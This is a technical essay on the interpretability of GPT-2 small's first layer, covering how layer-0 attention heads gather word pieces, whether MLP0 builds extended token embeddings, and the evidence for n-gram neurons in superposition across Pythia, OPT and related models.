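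A similar argument appears on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. One participant notes that masking can produce good performance on vision tasks even in a network with random weights. Another replies that you would eventually find a usable screw among enough randomly shaped bits of metal, and that this doesn't make a real screw's shape uninformative. That is fair, but explaining the function of a structure found by searching still requires evidence from outside the search, which here has to come from the ablations and the rotation.

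Chang and Bergen say that the turn at the first layer would fit with the full model making bigram predictions in its early layers, but they don't claim that the model actually does this.

### Whether one vector can do both

The first MLP layer's output could in principle both describe the current token and predict the next. Few tokens have exactly the same followers, so a precise enough prediction of what comes after "plasma" also identifies "plasma". Nostalgebraist considered this possibility in 2020 and doubted it, partly because each later layer would have to learn separately how to recover the token from the prediction. That may require less extra learning than it seems, since head 7 in layer 10 matches tokens to their effective embeddings with a single matrix, which it needs to attend anyway.

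A good description of the current token also contains most of what a bigram prediction needs. In the table above, one linear map between the trained embeddings is enough for a correlation of 0.921. The map's matrix A allows the score e(b) · A e(a) to change when a and b are swapped. If MLP0 supplies even part of this map while it fills out the description, its output will favour likely next tokens.

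The neurons' inputs and outputs might show whether they mainly describe the current token or predict the next. A neuron that only predicted would respond to "Barack" and write " Obama", whereas a describing neuron could respond to and write much the same set of words. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, projected the input and output vectors of GPT-2 medium's neurons onto the vocabulary and found that each pair tended to be similar. This somewhat favours description, but the result isn't specific to the first layer, and predicting neurons could also produce it because words that often follow one another tend to be related.

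MLP0 could have started as something close to a bigram table and shifted during training toward describing the current token, as later layers learned to use it. In the retrained GPT-2 small, the bigram subnetworks' match to bigram predictions peaked more than a thousand steps after the full model had begun to move away from those predictions. After that, the subnetworks needed more weights to match equally well. Chang and Bergen think the model may have partly reused the bigram subnetworks' weights for subtler predictions.

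To find out how GPT-2 small uses MLP0's output, one could use path patching to replace the token-specific part of that output with an average, either on the direct route to the final scores or on the route through layers 1 to 11. If the output serves mainly to predict the next token directly, averaging it on the direct route should raise the loss, especially where the next token often follows the current one. If averaging it there has little effect but averaging it on the other route raises the loss greatly, the output serves mostly as input to later layers.

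The second outcome would not rule out that later layers might be reading a prediction in order to refine it. Swapping the effective embeddings of two tokens with nearly the same followers, such as " Monday" and " Tuesday", would help test this. The swap should change little if later layers use only the predicted followers, but if they use the token's identity, the model should give the wrong day when the passage later repeats it. The wrong day is more likely, because late heads can pick out individual tokens from MLP0's vectors.

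## How first-layer attention gathers the other pieces of a word

MLP0 can respond to a whole word only if the attention heads in layer 0 have first brought the word's other pieces to the position of its last piece. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". A head at "iens" has to pick out " sap" from all the earlier tokens, based on either which token it is or how close it is. Kamoda and colleagues separated these two influences using only the model's weights.

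### Six terms in one attention score

Layer-0 attention reads only token and position embeddings, so the score that a head at position i gives to position j has a short formula:

sᵢⱼ = x̂ᵢ W_QK x̂ⱼ + b_QK · x̂ⱼ, where x̂ᵢ = (e(tᵢ) + pᵢ) / σᵢ

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and b_QK comes from the head's query bias. Both absorb the linear parts of LayerNorm. The keys also have a bias, but it adds the same amount to the score of every position j, so the softmax cancels it.

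Each x̂ is the sum of a token part and a position part, so multiplying out gives six terms:

| Term | Formula | What it relates |
|---|---|---|
| T_ee | e(tᵢ) W_QK e(tⱼ) / σᵢσⱼ | Current token and earlier token |
| T_pp | pᵢ W_QK pⱼ / σᵢσⱼ | Current position and earlier position |
| T_pe | pᵢ W_QK e(tⱼ) / σᵢσⱼ | Current position and earlier token |
| T_ep | e(tᵢ) W_QK pⱼ / σᵢσⱼ | Current token and earlier position |
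| T_e | b_QK · e(tⱼ) / σⱼ | Earlier token alone |
| T_p | b_QK · pⱼ / σⱼ | Earlier position alone |

The separation is slightly imperfect, because σ depends on the token and the position together.

Kamoda and colleagues subtracted the terms one at a time in heads 1 and 7 and found that the mixed terms, T_pe and T_ep, contributed less than the other four. An attention score in layer 0 is therefore roughly a token part plus a position part. The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product, so an earlier token gets the most attention when it both fits the current token and is in a favoured position.

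### Pairs that spell words

T_ee is the term that can pick out " sap" specifically for "iens". When Kamoda and colleagues ranked all 50,257 tokens by their T_ee with "iens" in head 7, " sap" came first, "Al" (as in "Aliens") second, and the lower-case " al" fifth. Head 4 also ranked " sap" first, with " Sap" third.

The same calculation turns up names, chemical compounds and dates:

| Current token | High-ranking earlier tokens in head 7 | In other heads |
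|---|---|---|
| "yo" | "Tok" (1st) | "Tok" (1st in head 3, 6th in head 4) |
| " Korea" | " North" (1st), " South" (3rd) | " North" (1st in head 4) |
| " chloride" | " aluminum" (1st), " copper" (3rd), " sodium" (7th) | " potassium" (2nd in head 10) |
| " century" | " 21" (1st), " twentieth" (6th) | " 19" (1st in head 3) |
| " Obama" | " President" (2nd), " Michelle" (3rd) | " Barack" (3rd in heads 1 and 4, 5th in head 5) |

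Several of these current tokens are already complete words, so the heads' preferences extend to phrases as well.

The preferences are also strong enough to affect attention substantially. T_ee in head 7 ranges from about −35 to 31. After the division by 8, an earlier token with a T_ee of 31 gets e^(31/8), or about 48, times the weight of a token with a T_ee of zero, if everything else is equal.

Kamoda and colleagues chose these examples because they support detokenization, and their lists omit some tokens. For "iens" in head 7, they leave out the tokens ranked third and fourth, which may not form words with it. The exact ranks should also carry little weight, since " Peter" ranks first for " Jackson" in head 7 in one of their lists and " Michael" ranks first in another. Still, " sap" would rank first by chance only once in about 50,000 tries.

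### The preference for nearby tokens

A " sap" three hundred tokens back is probably not part of the current word, although its T_ee would be nearly the same as that of a nearby " sap". The position terms account for the distance.

T_p depends only on the earlier position. In heads 1 and 7 it rises almost steadily from the start of the text to the end, so it is always highest for the latest tokens the head can attend to. T_pp goes up and down in waves, but it also tends to be higher for nearby positions. After the softmax, the sum of T_p and T_pp puts most of the weight on nearby tokens, and the waves almost vanish.

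If the score rises by a fixed amount a with each position, the attention weights decay exponentially with distance, so a token d positions back gets e^(−ad/8) times the weight of the current one. With a = 1.6 the weight falls by a factor of e every 5 tokens, and with a = 0.16 every 50 tokens. These values are only illustrations, but they show how one head can attend mostly to the last few tokens while another, with a slope a tenth as steep, averages over a paragraph.

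Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with average attention weights on OpenWebText at position 500. Head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, as its position terms predict. Head 1 attended mostly to the current position, far more than its position terms predict, because its T_ee reaches 127 and is highest when the earlier token matches the current one.

The first position is an exception because its embedding has an unusually large variance, which makes σ₀ large. Its score before division is negative, so dividing by a large σ₀ brings it closer to zero and gives the first token a higher score than its neighbours. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this lets the first token serve as an attention sink, a position that receives a head's spare attention. In longer texts, T_p raises the scores of nearby tokens above that of the first token, and the sink may go unused.

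### Testing each head against bigram counts

Kamoda and colleagues compared T_ee with how often pairs of tokens occur next to each other in OpenWebText, because hand-picked examples can't show how often a head prefers the right token. For each current token they ranked the whole vocabulary by T_ee and checked whether the tokens that usually come before it were near the top.

Kamoda and colleagues summarized each ranking with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of bigram occurrences above a threshold against false positives as the threshold moves. A score of 1 means that the head ranks the usual predecessors above everything else, and a random ranking scores 0.5. For "iens", head 7 scored 0.90 and head 1 scored 0.57. Averaged over all current tokens, the scores ranged from 0.88 for head 7 to 0.29 for head 5, with head 11 at 0.81, head 6 at 0.79 and head 1 at 0.40.

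Head 5's AUROC of 0.29 is surprisingly low. A head that attends to repeats ranks the current token first, but that token is only one of 50,257, so its rank barely affects the AUROC. To score this low, head 5 must also rank the usual predecessors well below average.

The test measures something broader than detokenization. The token " of" often precedes " the", so a head gets credit for ranking " of" highly for " the", although "of the" is neither a word nor a name. Common tokens also precede almost every other token, so a head whose T_ee favoured common tokens would score above 0.5 without having learned any particular pair.

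The test leaves out T_e, which partly offsets this problem in head 7. T_e has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so it shifts the head's attention away from common tokens whatever the current token is. The correlation is weaker in head 1, at −0.31. Head 7 therefore probably attends less to common words, and more to the rare pieces needed to rebuild a broken word, than its T_ee alone suggests.

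### Sorting the heads by how far back they look

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, starts from position. The three terms that contain the earlier position (T_pp, T_ep and T_p) form a positional kernel, which is the attention pattern a head would have if every token in the text were the same. The three that contain the earlier token form a content weight, and

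αᵢⱼ = kernelᵢⱼ · contentᵢⱼ / Σₖ kernelᵢₖ · contentᵢₖ

LayerNorm again prevents an exact split. Gibson used an approximation that typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to different positions. The kernels in layer 0 have three shapes: some heads attend only to nearby tokens, some attend gradually less to more distant tokens, and some attend almost equally to the whole text.

Gibson earlier classified the twelve heads by these patterns and by the content each head attends to most. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens and depend strongly on content, so Gibson calls them detokenization heads. Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 average over roughly the last 50 tokens. Heads 1 and 5 attend to duplicates of the current token, head 1 only nearby and head 5 throughout the text. Gibson left head 11 unclassified, though it behaves much like the averaging heads.

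| Head | AUROC against bigram counts | Gibson's group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | Detokenization |
| 11 | 0.81 | Unclassified |
| 6 | 0.79 | Averaging |
| 0 | 0.73 | Averaging |
| 4 | 0.69 | Detokenization |
| 3 | 0.63 | Detokenization |
| 10 | 0.62 | Averaging |
| 2 | 0.55 | Averaging |
| 8 | 0.44 | Averaging |
| 1 | 0.40 | Duplicates |
| 9 | 0.40 | Averaging |
| 5 | 0.29 | Duplicates |

Both methods classify head 7 as a detokenization head and rule out heads 1 and 5. They disagree about heads 3, 4, 6 and 11 because the AUROC measures token affinity without position, while Gibson's classification starts with position.

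An invented example shows how much position can change the result. Suppose two heads both weight " sap" 10 times as heavily as any other token, but one head's positional kernel decays over 5 tokens and the other's over 50. Based on position alone, the previous token gets about 15% of the first head's attention and 2% of the second's. If that token is " sap", the shares rise to 64% and 17%. The heads have the same token affinity and would get the same AUROC, but the first head's output is mostly " sap", while the second's is mostly a blend of other tokens.

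Heads 6 and 11 may, like the second head, favour the right neighbours but spread their attention widely, in which case a high AUROC doesn't make them good at joining pieces. Heads 3 and 4 attend to the right positions, and each ranks the correct piece first in some examples. Their average scores may be middling because they specialize, since the AUROC averages over every token in the vocabulary and many tokens never need joining to anything. For bringing " sap" to "iens", Gibson's grouping seems the better guide, because a head can only join neighbouring pieces if it attends to neighbouring positions.

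A third method supports parts of the grouping. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. The features in GPT-2 small's layer 0 include some for single tokens and some for bigrams. Nine of the ten features most closely tied to head 5 respond to duplicate tokens, and head 9's features track longer-range context.

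The same work also suggests that a single label per head is too simple. Only 14 of the model's 144 heads had ten top features that all seemed related, so over 90% of heads appear to do at least two tasks. On the sentences about Mary and John, replacing layer 0's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction noticeably reduced the model's preference for the right name, so the autoencoder's features must miss some of what the heads pass on.

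### How the averaging heads feed MLP0

The averaging heads also bring information to "iens", but about the whole passage. Half of the heads in layer 0 do this, so MLP0 receives much more than the pieces of the current word.

Gibson approximated their combined output with a simple sum. The sum is inexact because the denominator in the formula for αᵢⱼ depends on every token in the context, but the denominator stays fairly constant in a head that averages over many tokens. If attention is spread evenly over m tokens and their content weights vary independently, the denominator's relative standard deviation is 1/√m times that of a single content weight, which is 14% of it for 50 tokens and 45% for 5. The approximation therefore works much better for the averaging heads than for heads 3, 4 and 7.

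Gibson then made three simplifications. The current token is always " the", at the middle of the 1,024 positions. Each head's denominator is a constant taken from one ordinary "calibration text". All six heads share a single kernel, since theirs are similar. Their combined output becomes

averaging heads(i) ≈ Σⱼ kernelᵢⱼ · o(tⱼ)

where o(t) is a vector that depends only on the token t. This is close to a bag of tokens, a representation that records which words occur in a passage and ignores their order. Here order matters only in that recent tokens count for more.

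In the earlier analysis, Gibson calls o(t) an "extended embedding", but the term means something different in the extended embedding claim about MLP0. Gibson's vector comes from attention heads and carries information about t to later positions, where it helps to identify the kind of text. The effective embedding E(t) comes from MLP0 and describes t at its own position.

Since a neuron's input is linear in what the heads write, each token in the passage makes its own contribution to it. For neuron u, leaving out the scaling by LayerNorm,

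input from averaging heads ≈ Σⱼ kernelᵢⱼ · (wᵤ · o(tⱼ))

Computing wᵤ · o(t) for every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens push the neuron up or down. Neurons 300 and 704 both respond to British text. Their inputs rise with " favour", " whilst", " Labour" and " NHS". For neuron 704, the tokens that lower the input most include " color", " gotten", " GOP" and " baseball". Each neuron adds up weak evidence from many words, much as a naive Bayes spam filter does.

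Neuron 1710 responds to religious text, 508 to astronomy and 1498 to computer code. Neuron 704 didn't fire on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for subjects that the text never mentions. Neuron 727, which responds to election coverage, has "tarian" and a one-token form of "Libertarian" among its 50 strongest inputs. Like "keley", "tarian" may be distinctive enough to activate a neuron without the rest of its word.

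*positional kernels of attention heads*, a shorter account of the method, finds about 100 contextual neurons among the 3,072 in layer 0 (about 3%), using a cutoff of 5.0 for a token's contribution. The count depends on the cutoff, and neurons below it can still take some input from the averaging heads. The published labels also make the neurons look tidier than they are. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek R1 write most of the labels from the lists of top tokens, and told it to leave out neurons whose lists were full of odd fragments.

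### How accurate the bag of tokens is

To test the approximation, Gibson replaced the current token with " the" at each position of a text, ran the model, and recorded what the six heads contributed to a neuron. Across 1,000 OpenWebText documents, the median correlation between predicted and actual contributions was about 0.95. The median share of variance left unexplained was 14%.

The match is worse at individual positions. In the earlier analysis, the prediction for neuron 1710 was off by about ±0.5 in places, though it was usually right about whether the neuron fired. An error this large matters most near the point where the neuron switches on, since GELU turns −0.5 into −0.15 and 0.5 into 0.35.

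Some errors are systematic. The approximation underestimates neuron 1710's input on the Bible, where an unusual density of stop words (common words such as "the") changes the denominators of some heads. A calibration text closer to the Bible would probably reduce this error. The choice of " the" as the current token is harder to fix. In real text the current token changes at every position, and it affects both the heads' attention and the neuron's input directly. The high correlation therefore applies to the heads' contribution at " the", and the neurons' activity on ordinary text could be less predictable.

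### How contextual neurons limit both claims

MLP0's output for " the" differs between a British newspaper and an American one because of neurons 300 and 704. Part of the output therefore carries information about the surrounding text, which the effective embedding leaves out. A later head that attends to " the" can use this information as well as the identity of the word.

The size of this effect is less clear. Neuron 704 seems to write in roughly the opposite direction to neuron 300, so the two may partly cancel. The number of contextual neurons is also weak evidence of how much later layers use their output. These neurons limit the extended embedding claim but don't refute it, because the claim requires only that the token's own description be the main part.

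The averaging heads limit the detokenization claim because MLP0's output can depend on earlier tokens without representing any word that they form. If the output at "tarian" changes when "Liber" is replaced with a fragment from a cookery text, the cause could be a neuron that recognizes "Libertarian", or a neuron for political text that now receives less evidence of that topic. A fair test would keep the topic fixed and change only whether the pieces form a word, for instance by moving "Liber" a few tokens further back. The output of the averaging heads would barely change, while a mechanism that joins neighbouring pieces should fail to join these.

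### When the word is already whole

Kamoda and colleagues say that something should switch this mechanism off for words that are already single tokens, but they don't say what the switch is or where it is. It can't depend only on whether the current token is a whole word, because " Jackson" is a whole word and the " Michael" before it still matters.

Of the six terms, only T_ee and T_ep contain the current token's embedding, and T_ep contributes relatively little in the heads tested. Apart from the effect of σᵢ, such a switch in layer-0 attention would therefore have to lie mostly in T_ee. For a word that needs no other pieces, no earlier token would score much higher than the rest.

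Even that wouldn't stop the head from copying. Attention weights always sum to one, so when no token is preferred, the position terms determine where the head attends, and it copies nearby tokens. In a short text the first token could take the leftover attention, but its advantage shrinks as the text grows, so attention may never switch off completely. The unwanted copy would do little harm if no neuron in MLP0 responded to that pair of tokens.

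## Neurons that respond to multi-token words and n-grams

After a head in layer 0 copies " sap" to the position of "iens", MLP0 receives both pieces in one input vector. A neuron that fires when both are present, but stays near zero for either one alone, would detect the word "sapiens". Such a neuron is easy to construct in theory, and researchers have found many that behave like it in other language models, but there is very little evidence from GPT-2 small.

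### One neuron, two pieces

Suppose each piece adds 4 to a neuron's input and the bias is −6.

| Pieces present | Input | GELU output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 1.95 |
| Only one | 4 − 6 = −2 | −0.05 |
| Neither | −6 | Nearly 0 |

These weights and the bias are twice those in the earlier "Libertarian" example. Doubling them raises the output for the pair from 0.84 to 1.95 and moves the output for a single piece closer to zero, from −0.16 to −0.05. Larger input weights and a more negative bias therefore separate the pair from a single piece more clearly.

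To check that a neuron detects the pair, and doesn't just respond a little to each piece, one can compare all four cases:

interaction = n(both) − n(first only) − n(second only) + n(neither)

Here the interaction is 1.95 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0, or about 2.05. Without GELU it would be zero, because the inputs for "both" and "neither" add up to −4, and so do the two single-piece inputs.

The neuron can also be sensitive to order. It receives "iens" directly from the token embedding, but it receives " sap" after an attention head's value and output matrices have transformed it. If the two tokens swapped places, each would reach the neuron as a different vector.

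The contribution of " sap" depends on how much attention it gets. Of the two invented heads compared earlier, one gave " sap" 64% of its attention and the other 17%. If " sap" adds 4 to the neuron's input at 64%, it adds only about 1.1 at 17%, so the total input is −0.9 and the neuron stays off.

Longer sequences work the same way. With three pieces and a bias of −10, the input is 2 when all three are present and −2 when one is missing.

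### More pairs than neurons

GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. MLP0 has 3,072 neurons, so each would have to respond to about 822,000 pairs to cover them all. Most of these pairs never occur in text, but even if only one in ten thousand were worth detecting, that would leave about 250,000, or 82 per neuron. There are about 127 trillion possible three-token sequences, and only 36,864 neurons in all twelve MLP layers combined. MLP0 also needs neurons for single tokens and for the topic of the text.

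A layer with one neuron per n-gram could therefore cover only a small selection. To cover more, each neuron has to respond to many n-grams, and that has a side effect. Let f(a) be what the earlier token adds to a neuron's input and g(b) what the current token adds, and say that the neuron fires when the sum is above a threshold c. If it fires on both "social security" and "prime factors", then

f(social) + g(security) + f(prime) + g(factors) > 2c

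The inputs for "social factors" and "prime security" are made up of the same four terms, so they also add up to more than 2c. At least one of them is therefore above c, and the neuron fires on that phrase too.

Kamoda and colleagues found that some first-layer heads in GPT-2 small attend much more strongly between some pairs of tokens than others. The argument is therefore wrong to assume that a head passes on the earlier token equally strongly whatever the current token is. A head could prevent the false alarm by attending less to " prime" from " security". Still, a neuron that covers dozens of unrelated pairs will probably fire on some wrong ones.

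### How several neurons can share a pair

The layer can get around this if later components read several neurons at once. In this invented example, each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security":

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| prime factors | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
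| credit card | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

No single neuron identifies "social security", but a later component can do so by adding up the three neurons' outputs and applying a threshold anywhere between 3 and 6. MLP0's neurons can form 4.8 billion different sets of three, more than the number of possible token pairs. Far fewer sets are usable, because sets that share two neurons are hard to tell apart and each neuron has only 768 input weights and a bias to make it fire on the right pairs.

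Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, argue that n-grams are unusually well suited to this kind of superposition. When two features share neurons, a later component may mistake one for the other, or it may misread the total when both are present. The second problem is much harder to correct with a function like GELU. It becomes less common as features get rarer, since two independent features that each occur at one position in a thousand coincide at only one in a million. With bigrams it never arises, because only one bigram can end at any given position. (A bigram and a trigram can end at the same position, so this holds only among n-grams of the same length.)

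Gurnee and colleagues also worked out an idealized case in which n mutually exclusive features have to pass through just two dimensions. They placed the features at equal distances around a circle of radius α and recovered them with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the right feature to come out as 1 and all the others as 0, the radius and the bias b must satisfy

α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

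| Features in two dimensions | Radius α | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −505.8 |

When more features share the space, the weights are larger and the bias is more negative, as in the pair detector above. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this combination in Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, and found far more of it in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. This evidence of superposition is indirect, because the construction has one output neuron per feature and compresses only the vector in between. They also acknowledge that something else could cause the same weight pattern.

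### What "n-gram neuron" can mean

The phrase covers four different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim about a neuron | What would show it |
|---|---|
| It fires on "social security" | It is active almost every time the phrase occurs |
| It fires only on "social security" | It is almost never active on anything else in a large and varied text |
| It causes later layers to use the phrase as a unit | Changing its output changes predictions that depend on the phrase |
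| It encodes the phrase jointly with other neurons | A weighted sum of several neurons identifies the phrase better than any one of them |

A neuron can pass the test for firing on a phrase and still be far from selective for it. Suppose "social security" makes up one in a million bigrams, and a neuron fires on every instance of it and on 0.1% of all other bigrams. In ordinary text, only about one in a thousand of the neuron's activations would be on "social security". But in a test set with 2,000 examples of the phrase and 8,000 counterexamples, it would fire 2,008 times, and 99.6% of those activations would be on the phrase.

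### Where the term detokenization comes from

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced the term "de-tokenization" for early neurons. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they had made almost no progress on early MLP neurons in ordinary language models, so they trained models with a different activation function in place of GELU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Because of the softmax, the most active neurons suppress the rest, so activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly its full size, while one spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors keeping each feature in its own neuron.

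Using SoLU alone reduced performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation removed this loss, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that it also brought back some superposition, because LayerNorm scales up the small, spread-out activations that SoLU had shrunk.

They then spent one or two minutes on each of 60 neurons from every SoLU model and 60 from the matching ordinary model, without knowing which type of model each neuron came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU and 35% without.

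Many early neurons in the models with 16 to 64 layers seemed to respond to compound words or to words split into several tokens. One fired on "ing" after the token "Trend". Elhage and colleagues proposed that early layers convert the tokenizer's artificial units into more meaningful ones, and that later layers do the reverse to produce output.

The "Trending" neuron fires on its word, at least in the examples that activate it most, but it is less certain that it fires only on that word. Elhage and colleagues called this part of their work exploratory and said they were not very confident in most of their interpretations. In a later note, they said they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning when it is very active and several when it is less active. They didn't test whether later layers used the "Trending"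 neuron.

The models also use a different activation function from GPT-2 small, and this difference matters most here. Anthropic chose SoLU to push features into single neurons, so clean word neurons in these models are weak evidence that a model with GELU, such as GPT-2 small, has them too. The earlier failure with ordinary models is some evidence that it does not.

### Compound words in Pythia

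Gurnee and colleagues looked for word neurons in ordinary GELU models, using seven sizes of Pythia from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "blood pressure", that mean something quite different from their separate words. For each phrase they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with the first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with a different first word followed by the second word. The last two sets stop a neuron from scoring well by responding to one word alone.

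Researchers trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that may use only a few neurons, to recognize each phrase from activations at its last token. For every phrase, they found many single neurons that could almost perfectly separate passages containing it from the other passages.

In ordinary text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When Gurnee and colleagues ran 10 billion tokens through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were in German words that start with "Schönhe", so someone who saw only those examples would think it detected one German word.

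All of the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision. They fired on most instances of their phrase but also fired when it was absent.

But the sum of three neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. Some other inputs activated the individual neurons more strongly than the phrase did, as in the invented table above. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They published similar plots for all 21 phrases, using neurons from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

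A probe might need three neurons even without superposition. For example, a model might represent living female footballers with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for footballers, and a probe would need all three. The "social security" neurons don't fit this pattern well, because each mostly stays inactive when only one of the two words is present, and each responds to many sequences unrelated to the phrase.

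Pythia 1B seems to use small, overlapping groups of neurons to represent phrases, rather than spreading the information evenly over a whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in each of layers 1 to 4 with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons, and the neurons did better. If the information were spread evenly, the random mixtures would have done about as well. Usually between one and five neurons stood out for each phrase, followed by a long tail of weaker ones.

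Gurnee and colleagues ablated other kinds of neurons, including some that respond to French text, but they did not report ablating the compound-word neurons. A probe can show that a group of neurons contains enough information to identify "social security", but later layers may get that information from somewhere else.

Pythia 160M, one of the seven models, has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small. Compound words needed similar numbers of neurons at all model sizes, so there is no sign that this kind of coding appears only in large models. The layers of the two models don't correspond exactly, because the attention heads and the MLP in each Pythia layer read the same input. Pythia's layer 0 MLP therefore depends only on the current token and can't detect an n-gram. Gurnee and colleagues left that layer out. In GPT-2 small, MLP0 reads the residual stream after attention has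 written to it, so it could detect pairs one layer earlier.

### Dedicated detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter definition to OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron with a negative input outputs exactly zero and is clearly off. They called a neuron a token detector if it met three conditions on a sample of over 5 million tokens:

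1. No more than five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. It fires at least 95% of the time when one of the tokens it detects is present.
3. The tokens that meet the second condition together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

This tests whether the neuron fires on a token and on little else. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most fired on variants of a single word, such as " school", " Schools" and " schooling".

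Voita and colleagues found the same general pattern for bigrams and trigrams as for single tokens. Larger models had more specialized neurons, and each layer mostly covered n-grams that the layer below it did not. The difference between large and small models was even greater for bigrams and trigrams.

These results are stronger evidence for selective neurons than any from Pythia, but counting the bigrams that trigger a neuron is less reliable when the bigrams are pieces of words. If "iens" almost always follows " sap" in a text, a neuron that responds to "iens" regardless of what comes before it will also have very few triggering bigrams. Distinguishing such a neuron from a real pair detector would require testing it on "iens" after tokens it rarely follows.

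Model size probably explains much of the contrast with Pythia. Each layer of the largest OPT model has more than 35,000 neurons, over eleven times as many as a layer of GPT-2 small, so it can dedicate some of them to particular n-grams. GPT-2 small is about the size of the smallest OPT model. If the trend across OPT sizes carries over, GPT-2 small should have few dedicated n-gram neurons and rely mostly on shared ones.

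Voita and colleagues also scored each token detector's output vector against the vocabulary. A neuron that responds to variants of "weather" raises the scores of " patterns" and " conditions" and lowers the score of " weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors had outputs that pointed away from the tokens that trigger them. In GPT-2 small, neurons like this would help counteract the tendency of tied embeddings to repeat the current token. But the method measures only a neuron's direct effect on the next-token scores, so it can't show whether later layers use the neuron to recognize a word.

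### Universal neurons in retrained copies of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that reappear when the same model is trained again. They used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random starting weights. None of these copies has OpenAI's weights. They took one copy and compared each of its neurons with every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens of text:

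excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons (about 1,530 of 36,864) were universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 medium. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the only reason for the difference, because only 1.26% of neurons were universal in the similarly sized Pythia 160M.

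The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. In GPT-2 medium, whose neurons Gurnee and colleagues show in most detail, unigram neurons were mostly in the first two layers. Many had near-duplicates that responded differently to variants of the same word, such as "on" with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The researchers concluded that the token embedding may lack some information about individual tokens, and that the model uses these neurons to build an "extended" embedding with more capacity. This supports the idea that MLP0 completes the description of the current token, but it is not evidence about whether MLP0 joins tokens.

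They list no family of n-gram neurons. That is weak evidence that GPT-2 has none, because their automated tests did not check for specific pairs of tokens. Each test measured how much of a neuron's variance a yes-or-no label explained, and most labels were grammatical categories or properties of a single token, such as whether it contains a digit. A neuron for "social security" would probably have matched none of these labels.

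The search for universal neurons would also tend to miss n-grams in superposition. Two copies of a model could both encode "social security" with three neurons each, but use those neurons for quite different sets of other phrases. No neuron in one copy would correlate strongly with any neuron in the other, even though both copies recognize the phrase.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the previous token. One fires whenever the previous token contains a comma, and similar neurons were most common in layers 4 to 6. Like n-gram detectors, these neurons depend on an earlier token, but they don't depend on the current one, so they don't detect pairs of tokens. They show that some MLPs after the first two layers still represent the previous token.

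### Interventions from 2025 and 2026

Two later studies come closer to testing whether the model uses what these neurons compute. One of them, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), ablated universal neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from scratch. This significantly increased the loss and the KL divergence from the normal predictions, and universal neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. So the models depend on these neurons as a group. If most of them are unigram neurons, as the earlier work on GPT-2 medium suggests, the result is better evidence for the extended embedding claim than for detokenization.

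*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studies how Llama2-7B joins word pieces, using activation patching on matched pairs of inputs. In English, it traces the joining to layer 1, where attention carries information about the earlier pieces to the last one and the MLP combines it with the embedding already there. This is causal evidence for the mechanism of the pair-detecting neuron, but it applies to the MLP as a whole and doesn't show how many neurons take part or what else they respond to. Llama's MLP also multiplies two separate projections of its input, so its neurons may detect pairs somewhat differently from GPT-2's GELU neurons.

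### How much comes from GPT-2 small

None of the evidence for neurons that detect words or n-grams comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues found them in Anthropic's SoLU models, Gurnee and colleagues in Pythia, and Voita and colleagues in OPT. The work on universal neurons studied only retrained copies of GPT-2 small and didn't identify n-gram neurons in them. Busigin and Pinter intervened on a model more than fifty times larger than GPT-2 small.

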